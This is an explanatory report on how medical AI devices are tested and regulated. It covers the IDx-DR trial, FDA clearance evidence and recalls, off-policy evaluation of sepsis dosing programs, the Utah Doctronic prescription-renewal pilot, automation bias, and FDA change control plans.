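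Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on accuracy, but their trial was too small to detect any but large differences. If Black participants made up the same share of the diseased group as of the whole analysed group (28%), there were about 56 of them, and the margin of error for sensitivity among them was roughly nine percentage points. Black participants also made up 47% of the people whose results the investigators could not analyse. The investigators reported no significant difference in race between the analysed and unanalysed groups, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages.

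An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on an earlier laboratory set of images. The paper gives several explanations for the ten-point drop. In the laboratory, the specialists had graded the same flat images that the software saw, while the Wisconsin readers had three-dimensional images covering more than twice the area. Novices also took the clinic photographs, and the patients were less selected. A company that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss three of every hundred diseased patients, rather than the thirteen it missed in the clinic.

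The FDA authorised the product in April 2018 "to automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. This group closely matches the people in the trial, which also excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The authorisation does not cover other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. Patients it clears may therefore still need an ordinary eye examination. The trial did not measure whether the patients the software referred saw a specialist or kept their sight.

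### Autonomous eye screening since 2018

Reported accuracy for later systems is similar or better. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, a review of retinal AI, gives about 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity for EyeArt in a trial of 942 patients. For AEYE-DS, it gives sensitivity of about 92% to 93% and specificity of about 89% to 94% in two trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) now reports three trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients; several of its authors work for the system's maker. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease needing referral across 30,405 screening episodes from the English national programme.

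These figures don't support ranking the products, because the trials used different patients, cameras and reference standards. In a Dutch study cited by *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91% depending on which grading standard the researchers applied, a wider spread than most of the gaps between products. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, which assessed IDx-DR and a European system in routine screening at a diabetes centre, adds that many studies use high-quality image sets and overlook the missing and poor images of ordinary practice.

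The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller field of view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new, company-funded study of the changed system. Eight primary care practices enrolled patients from 3 March to 30 November 2023, so the fieldwork alone took nearly nine months. The paper calls the study preregistered, but the registration date it gives, 29 March, is after enrolment began.

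There is less evidence that patients benefit. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a June 2026 review, finds that most studies of AI eye screening measure accuracy rather than patients' outcomes. One randomised trial, ACCESS, measured something closer to benefit, the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening. Autonomous screening raised that share to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Completion matters because fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. A system that misses 13% of cases could still find more disease than specialists do if more patients complete the screening.

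### The evidence behind other devices

Few authorised devices have been tested in a trial like this. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021), an early survey, reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, in which the maker runs the software on cases already collected.

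The findings of later surveys depend on what the researchers counted as evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Public documents described a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and indicated that there was none for 218 (24%). The information was missing for the remaining 180.

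Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a much stricter standard by looking for registered trials linked to each device authorised up to 5 December 2025. They found them for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve trials had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three measured something patients would notice directly, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and nine reported results for any subgroup. Three of the trials were linked to radiology devices, of which there were 1,059.

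The 2.5% is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, but they could not open some of the links and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Companies may also hold unpublished results. However, the paper's summary describes all 34 trials as prospective, while its detailed results class four as retrospective. The paper does not compare AI devices with devices that lack AI, so it cannot establish whether AI devices are unusual in this respect. The low figure for radiology also includes many scanners in which AI only sharpens the image, and few people would expect a mortality trial for each one.

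### Recalls

If the missing evidence matters, devices that lack it should fail more often once they are on sale. Two studies have looked for this pattern in recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a product or takes it off the market.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and 79 events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

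The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for companies listed on a stock exchange. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Large companies may also discover more faults because they sell more units. The study relied on public summaries, left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

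In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reused the 903 devices from Windecker's survey, of which 43 had been recalled by their manufacturers. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. But the rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% for standalone software, and Lee's analysis did not adjust for this.

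Most of the difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. For devices with missing study information, the estimated risk was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with an uncertainty range of 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues classify this as an increased risk because they require only an 80% probability that the true ratio exceeds one. Together, the two studies make a link between weak evidence and recalls plausible, but they do not establish that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls.

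### Equivalence and clinical benefit

Many defenders of the present system would say that these surveys judge devices by a standard they were not required to meet. A 510(k) submission has to show that a device is equivalent to a predicate, not that using it makes people healthier. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, writes that authorisation and clinical validation "answer different questions". ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) likewise cautions that the missing trials do not mean that the other devices are unsafe or ineffective. Abulibdeh and colleagues themselves accept that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA also receives reports from manufacturers after release. They add that outcome trials are expensive and the software may have changed by the time a trial ends.

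The reply is correct about the law, and for some devices it is also medically reasonable. Doctors already know that finding and treating diabetic retinopathy early prevents blindness, so software that detects it accurately very likely benefits patients who then get treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that there is no comparable evidence for the early detection of glaucoma. An equally accurate glaucoma detector might therefore help nobody, and only an outcome trial could show whether it benefits patients.

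The reply is a much weaker defence of devices with no clinical performance study at all. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tumour detector can do without a mortality trial if it has good accuracy figures from patients like its own. If it has neither, it knows from the clearance that the FDA found the product equivalent to a predicate device, but it has to find out the product's error rate on its own patients.

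## Testing in stages when the device makes decisions

Testers can compare eye-screening software's answer about a patient with a reference standard. A device that sets drug doses is harder to test, because each dose changes the patient's condition and therefore affects the device's next decision. Testers need to know how patients fare when the device sets their doses, preferably before exposing anyone to it.

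Developers therefore tend to test in stages, giving the device more influence over care at each one. Some products skip stages or go through them in a different order.

| Stage | What it can show | Risk to patients | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often the device agrees with past clinicians, and a rough estimate of its results | Loss of privacy only | What follows from choices clinicians rarely made |
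| Silent testing | Whether the device copes with today's patients and live data | Almost none | The effect of its choices, since nobody carries them out |
| Supervised use | How often clinicians accept its choices | Errors the supervisor misses | How it would do alone |
| Prospective trial | Patients' results compared with usual care | Direct, within the limits of a protocol | Rare harms and the behaviour of later versions |
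| Gradual release | Performance on large numbers in ordinary use | Direct, and growing as checks fall away | Harms that nobody is checking for |

### Recorded data

Developers start with recorded data because it is cheap and using it doesn't affect anyone's treatment. Records can contain what is needed to test a tumour detector, because the software's output doesn't change whether the patient had a tumour. But for a device that doses patients, they show only the results of the doses clinicians gave. If a patient died after receiving two litres of fluid, for example, the records don't show what would have happened with one litre.

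The records also omit some of the reasons for clinicians' choices. Suppose doctors give more of a drug to patients who look grey and clammy, but the database contains blood pressure and not appearance. High doses will then be associated with deaths, and a program trained on the database may treat lower doses as life-saving. Statisticians call this confounding. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, notes that methods of this kind assume no such factor is missing, which is rarely true. It recommends treating most of their output as hypotheses.

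### How off-policy evaluation works

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made one way to estimate how well a new way of making them would have worked. Importance sampling, a large family of these methods, gives more weight to patients whom clinicians treated as the device would have.

Write c(a|s) for the probability that clinicians choose action a for a patient in state s, and d(a|s) for the probability that the device would choose it. For a patient who went through k decisions, the weight w is the product of k ratios:

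w = d(a₁|s₁)/c(a₁|s₁) × d(a₂|s₂)/c(a₂|s₂) × … × d(aₖ|sₖ)/c(aₖ|sₖ)

Let G be the patient's outcome, say 1 for survival and 0 for death. The estimated survival rate under the device, over n patients, is then:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ)/n

The probability of any course of treatment depends on how likely each choice was and how likely the patient's body was to respond as it did. The body responds to a given dose in the same way whoever chose it, so the response probabilities cancel out of the ratio and testers need only the choice probabilities. They can read the device's from its code, but they have to estimate the clinicians' from the records, which adds error. Many testers divide by the sum of the weights instead of n, which introduces a small bias but makes the estimate steadier.

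Suppose the device always makes one definite choice, and clinicians make the same choice half the time. The ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, for each decision where they agreed and zero where they differed, and a single zero makes the patient's whole weight zero. Over ten decisions, the chance that they agreed every time is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about ten of 10,000 recorded patients keep any weight. If seven of those ten survived, the steadier version of the estimate gives a survival rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%.

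| Agreement at each decision | Patients left out of 10,000 after 10 decisions | After 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 115 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |

Large databases can therefore test a device that behaves much like the clinicians in them, but are nearly useless for one that behaves differently.

If clinicians or the device choose with some randomness, the weights vary and a few patients can dominate the result. Testers measure this with the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted patients who would be about as informative:

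ESS = (Σw)²/Σw²

In the example, ten patients have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, so the formula gives 10. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the weights add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099. The effective sample size is then 39,601/10,099, so the 100 patients count as about four.

Recent studies have had this problem with real patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested a learned policy for giving anti-clotting drugs after a stroke. The evaluation used 44,894 patients, but its effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21%. The commonly recommended minimum is 10%. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) included one learned policy whose effective sample size was 1.0 out of 500, because one patient carried 499.9 of the total weight of 500.

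Researchers have partial remedies. They can cap the weights, which makes the estimate less erratic but more biased. They can also fit a model that predicts outcomes directly, or combine such a model with weighting in "doubly robust" methods. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that these methods still depend on the effective sample size. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds annotations estimating what would have happened under treatments the patient did not get. On datasets of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, ideal annotations gave an effective sample size of 994. Doctors' guesses about real patients would be less accurate, and the test would depend partly on their opinion of the device's choices.

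A terrible policy can also score well in off-policy evaluation. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of never treating critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat these patients, and the records of those who were treated and died get weights near zero because the policy would not have treated them. Most of the deaths therefore drop out of the estimate. The researchers decided not to use the method.

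### The AI Clinician

Much of the argument over these methods has concerned the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. The program then used reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to better outcomes, to find a dose for each state.

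Komorowski and colleagues reported that the program's policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the program would have recommended. The mortality finding is weaker than it sounds, because patients who are recovering well tend to get ordinary doses that the program would also recommend.

The estimated value is less reliable when few patients received the treatment the AI Clinician would have chosen at every step. Two days of treatment in four-hour blocks involves 12 decisions. If doctors and the AI Clinician agreed half the time, only about four of the 17,083 patients would match on all 12.

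In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman and colleagues described importance sampling as in effect selecting the patients whose treatment matched the new policy. Their *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) advised readers of such studies to ask whether the program had all the information that influenced the doctors, how large the effective sample was, and whether the program would behave as intended on future patients. Jeter and colleagues also questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned good treatment at all. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the evaluation did not favour the program, because "little inference can be drawn" where its policy and the doctors' differ, regardless of which was right.

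That reply answers the charge of favouritism, but it also implies a more important problem. The records are least informative about decisions where a sepsis program differs from doctors, and those are the only decisions where it can improve on them.

Later work still has this problem. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presented a successor, AI Clinician II, which scored better than both the original and the doctors on three off-policy estimators. But all three estimators used the same records, so if the records omit some of the doctors' reasons for choosing treatments, all three estimates could be biased.

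*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and used patient records to count how often the AI Clinician's recommendations met those definitions. The program made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining it with penalties for such choices made it safer still. The patient's state and the recommended dose are enough to identify a hazardous choice, so this kind of test doesn't require guessing what would have happened to the patient if doctors had followed the recommendation. It can show that a program avoids known mistakes, but it can't show that the program's ordinary doses save lives.

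### Silent testing

In silent testing, also called shadow deployment, the device runs on live patient data, but the people giving care don't see its outputs. This reveals practical faults that testing on a clean research database would miss, such as laboratory results that arrive two hours late or a scanner that exports images in a new format.

*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes software that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen obstructed kidney as more likely to be obstructed than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. It scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The team traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the software scored between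 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. If the hospital had gone straight to supervised use, doctors would have seen the faulty predictions while treating infants.

Silent testing is much less informative about a device that makes a series of decisions. Suppose a silent insulin controller would have given four units at 8 a.m., but the nurse gives two. By noon the patient's glucose is high, and the controller recommends a large correction. If the controller had set the dose, the glucose might have been normal at noon, or dangerously low. After the first disagreement, the controller's recommendations are for a patient whose condition depends partly on the nurse's doses. A silent trial of any length can compare the controller's choices with the nurse's, but it can't show what would happen to the patient if the controller's choices were followed.

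### Autonomous surgery

Developers of surgical robots can partly avoid this problem by letting the robots operate on tissue that isn't part of a patient. In *SRT-H*, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on demonstrations of the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. The robot then completed all 17 steps of this part on each of eight gallbladders taken from pigs, without human intervention, and corrected some of its own mistakes.

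Unlike a silent trial, this experiment showed the results of the device's own actions. If the robot gripped the tissue badly, it had to deal with the consequences. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Pig organs on a bench also don't bleed or move with breathing, and bleeding is one of the main things a surgeon has to handle. The experiment shows that the robot can complete the steps under good conditions, so trials in live animals would be the natural next step before trials in patients.

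### Supervised use in Utah

In supervised use, the device makes real recommendations and a clinician approves each one before it takes effect. One example is a pilot in Utah, where the company Doctronic has used an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions since January 2026. The state waived some of its rules to allow the pilot. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

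Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study was weak evidence for the pilot's intended use, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood pressure drug.

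Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. The company has publicised a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. Reviewers judged 31% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds to be overly cautious.

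The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent fall, the doctor reading its summary would not know about it either. The specialists in the previous section had the same weakness, because they graded the same photographs as the software.

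Missing information is a concern in the Utah pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the pilot checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, which lacks laboratory results, blood pressure trends and notes from recent hospital stays. The memorandum argues that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics also renew medicines with limited information, but acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, though patients may decline both.

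About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the system, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

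In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension, complaining that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. The state refused, reasoning in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that the program was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision.

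### Whether a supervisor makes early release safe

Many people find Utah's reasoning natural. If a doctor has to approve every decision, patients seem to be at least as safe as before while the software gains experience. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, counts physician review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's meaningful safeguards.

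The reasoning assumes that doctors judge as well after seeing the software's answer as they would have alone. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong, suggest they don't. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

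Suppose a maker's safety case assumed that an experienced reader would correct 82% of the software's errors, letting 18% through. At the correction rate in this experiment, 54% would get through, three times as many. The experiment has limits, because almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no real patient was at risk. Rarer errors could make the problem worse, since a reviewer who has approved 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

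Explanations don't seem to solve the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by about three percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician's advice on intensive care doctors. The advice changed the doses they prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence.

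A device is also hard to supervise when it is meant to be better than current practice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* studied doctors who received safe and unsafe AI advice about simulated sepsis patients. The unsafe advice was the kind most clinicians would find inappropriate, and an independent panel checked it. According to the study's discussion, a program meant to improve on doctors will sometimes recommend something they would not have done, without giving a reason. The doctor cannot simply veto every surprising dose without losing the program's benefit, or accept them all without leaving patients unprotected from its mistakes.

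Fear of lawsuits may push reviewers to agree with an AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the case, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 49% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may therefore look worse in court than one who had no AI to consult.

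Supervision still reduces risk, and a doctor will probably stop a grossly wrong renewal. But how much it reduces risk depends on the task, and a maker can measure it. For a random share of cases, reviewers could make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. The maker could also insert known errors into the review queue, blocked from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many the reviewers catch. Without such a measurement, a 91% agreement rate could mean that the software is good or that the reviewers defer to it.

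### Prospective trials

A prospective trial can compare patients' outcomes under the device with outcomes under usual care. Investigators assign patients at random, so the groups should differ only by chance in how sick they are, including in ways that nobody records. This deals with the confounding that undermines recorded data. However, some patients receive the device's decisions before anyone knows whether those decisions are good. A careful protocol therefore restricts the permitted doses, provides for an independent committee to watch for harm, and specifies in advance which results would stop the trial.

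Trials that measure patients' health need many people. If 25% of sepsis patients die under usual care and investigators hope that the device will lower this to 22%, the number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.78)/(0.25 − 0.22)²

This comes to about 3,130, or 6,260 patients in total. The IDx-DR study needed only 900 participants because it measured accuracy, not patients' health.

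Investigators also have to decide how freely doctors in the device group can override the device. If doctors override a third of its doses, the trial measures the combination of device and doctors, and the result does not apply to the device acting alone. Doctors may also start treating patients in the comparison group the way the device would, which makes the two groups look more alike. Assigning whole hospitals to one group or the other avoids this but requires more patients.

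A finished trial provides little evidence about rare harms. If none of 3,130 patients in the device's group suffered a particular injury, the injury could still affect about one patient in 1,000. As with accuracy tests, the result applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

The Utah pilot has no such stage. None of the benchmarks in the draft agreement compares patients' health with that of people who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The state concedes in its memorandum that users select themselves in unknown ways, which makes safety and effectiveness hard to establish. Patients who seek out a chatbot may be younger, healthier or more organised than those who don't, so a low rate of harm among them might have little to do with the software.

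### Gradual release from supervision

Once some evidence supports a device, its maker can remove human checks a few at a time. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) define full autonomy broadly, as running a whole clinical workflow with people stepping in only for exceptions. They say that no current system fully achieves this. Autonomy in this sense is still some way off, but devices with narrower tasks can act alone much sooner.

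Under the draft agreement in Utah, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the 250-patient threshold applies to each drug class separately, and Fierce Healthcare reports that reviewers will look at only 10% of cases in the second phase.

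The difference matters because the pilot covers about 190 drugs. If the threshold is 250 patients overall, doctors would see an average of little more than one patient per drug, and some drugs might not come up at all. A threshold of 250 for each class would give much better coverage. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error are compatible with a serious-error rate of up to 1.2%. If all 1,250 renewals across the classes were free of serious errors, the rate could still be 0.24%, or 24 in every 10,000 renewals. Once reviewers sample only 5% of renewals, they will not see 19 out of 20 of the remaining errors.

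The agreement also does not define success. It lists what Doctronic will measure in each phase, such as agreement with doctors and, later, customer satisfaction, but sets no pass marks for these measures. In its reply to the medical board, the state said that Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving on, but gave no number.

The company may meanwhile change the system. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more medications after reviewers found many refusals too cautious. This might well improve the service, but the agreement rates measured before the change would come from a more cautious version than the one the state was releasing from supervision.

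The pilot has moved slowly through its phases. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every order and that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare also found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Nonalgorithmic, citing data obtained by journalists, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the early results. The two percentages probably measure different things, since the 2,317 may include requests that failed an identity check or concerned a drug not on the list.

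Releasing the device drug by drug would make more sense than releasing it by number of patients, because mistakes with some drugs do much more harm than mistakes with others. The state moved partly in this direction in May. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the state proposed in its memorandum to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor. These patients would also need to see a doctor at about 90 days. Doctors identified these dangers by reading the list of drugs, without any patient data.

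A maker can also keep a random share of patients under full review after ending it for the rest. Reviewers could then compare the two groups, and an increase in errors would show up in the reviewed group even if nobody complained. This comparison becomes more valuable as the device's decisions start to shape the records that people use to check it.

A draft Utah law published on 24 November 2026, which Nonalgorithmic describes, would require a licensed provider to conduct a meaningful review of each output from systems like these unless the company has a special agreement with the state. Checking only a sample of outputs, checking them after they reach the patient, confirming only that the system ran, or letting an output proceed unless somebody stops it would not count as meaningful review. Neither would review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information.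 By this definition, the later phases of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review, and the first phase qualifies only if the doctors know enough about each patient to judge the renewal. In October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

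## Approving changes in advance

A maker whose device has passed its tests will eventually want to change it. Hospitals buy new scanners, new data arrive, and doctors report mistakes that retraining might fix. Before releasing the improved version in the United States, the maker has to work out whether it needs the FDA's permission again.

### The default rule

A device with 510(k) clearance needs a new 510(k) before any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and before any major change to its intended use. The rule is stricter for Class III devices, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the original application, with some exceptions. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), manufacturers evaluate their own changes against these rules. They can release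 a minor change, such as a new logo on the start screen, after documenting it in their quality system.

Retraining seldom counts as minor, because it can change the model's answer for any patient, including those whom the old version got right.

The rule makes frequent updates impractical. A 510(k) decision typically takes about five months, so a company that retrained its model every three months would finish the second update before the FDA had decided on the first. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that European manufacturers often sell devices with a static model because of the cost and paperwork of a new assessment.

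A maker doesn't need to submit anything to the FDA to leave a model unchanged, even if the model's performance gets worse. If a hospital starts to treat sicker patients and a locked model's error rate doubles, the maker has no change to submit because the device is still the one the FDA cleared. If the maker retrains the model to fix this, it may have to wait for a new clearance. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a system for overseeing changing devices, adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual deterioration, because such deterioration is not a reportable event.

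### The argument over locking

A regulator can either authorise only the version it reviewed or authorise a model that continues to learn. Babic, Gerke and colleagues called this choice the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019).

Locking has the advantage that the evidence applies to the version in use, every hospital has the same version, and engineers can reproduce an error by running the same input through the same parameters. A model that learns from its users can also learn their mistakes. If the doctors at one hospital routinely miss a certain fracture, a model that retrains on their reports will learn to miss it too.

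Babic and colleagues objected that locking a model does not keep its risks constant, because patients and equipment change. They also saw risks in updating, since two similar patients might get different answers from different versions. They advised regulators to make continuous monitoring of these risks the priority.

The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper proposed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a maker would describe the changes it wanted to make and how it would test each one. The FDA would review the plan along with the device, and the maker could then release updates without a new submission, as long as they followed the plan.

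How much a maker loses by locking its model depends on how fast conditions change and how fast the maker can test a new version. If accuracy declines over a year, releasing a tested, locked model every three months gives most of the benefit of learning. Nightly learning has a clear advantage only when conditions change within days, which leaves hardly any time to check that the model has learned the right thing.

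Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices. Under it, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) or supplement. FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that the section covers devices of every kind.

### What a plan contains

The FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is the August 2025 reissue. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the reissue and lists the three parts of a plan: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

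A plan is optional, and a maker submits it with the device. It should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA names the authorised plan and its version number in the letter authorising the device. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device.

The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, so "improve the algorithm" would not be specific enough. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind to improve measured performance, making the device compatible with another make of scanner, and improving performance in one group of patients the device already covers. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device.

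Most of the detail belongs in the modification protocol, which has four components:

- Data management: how the maker will collect and label new data, keep the test data away from its developers, and stop them from learning too much about any test set it reuses.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining. The trigger could be a date, a certain quantity of new data, or drift, meaning a change over time in the device's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes.
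- Performance evaluation: the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker compares each new version with the last one and also with the original, which guards against a series of small losses.
- Update procedures: how the maker will install the update, inform users, monitor the results and, if necessary, return to an earlier version.

Under update procedures, the FDA also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker will rerun past patients' data through the new model and tell the patients if the difference matters clinically. For example, a new version of eye-screening software might refer someone whom the old version cleared last month.

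The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others. Suppose one planned change makes a heart alarm less sensitive to brief signals, to reduce false alarms, and another lets it work with a cheaper, noisier sensor. Each change could pass its own test, but the two together could cause the alarm to miss real emergencies.

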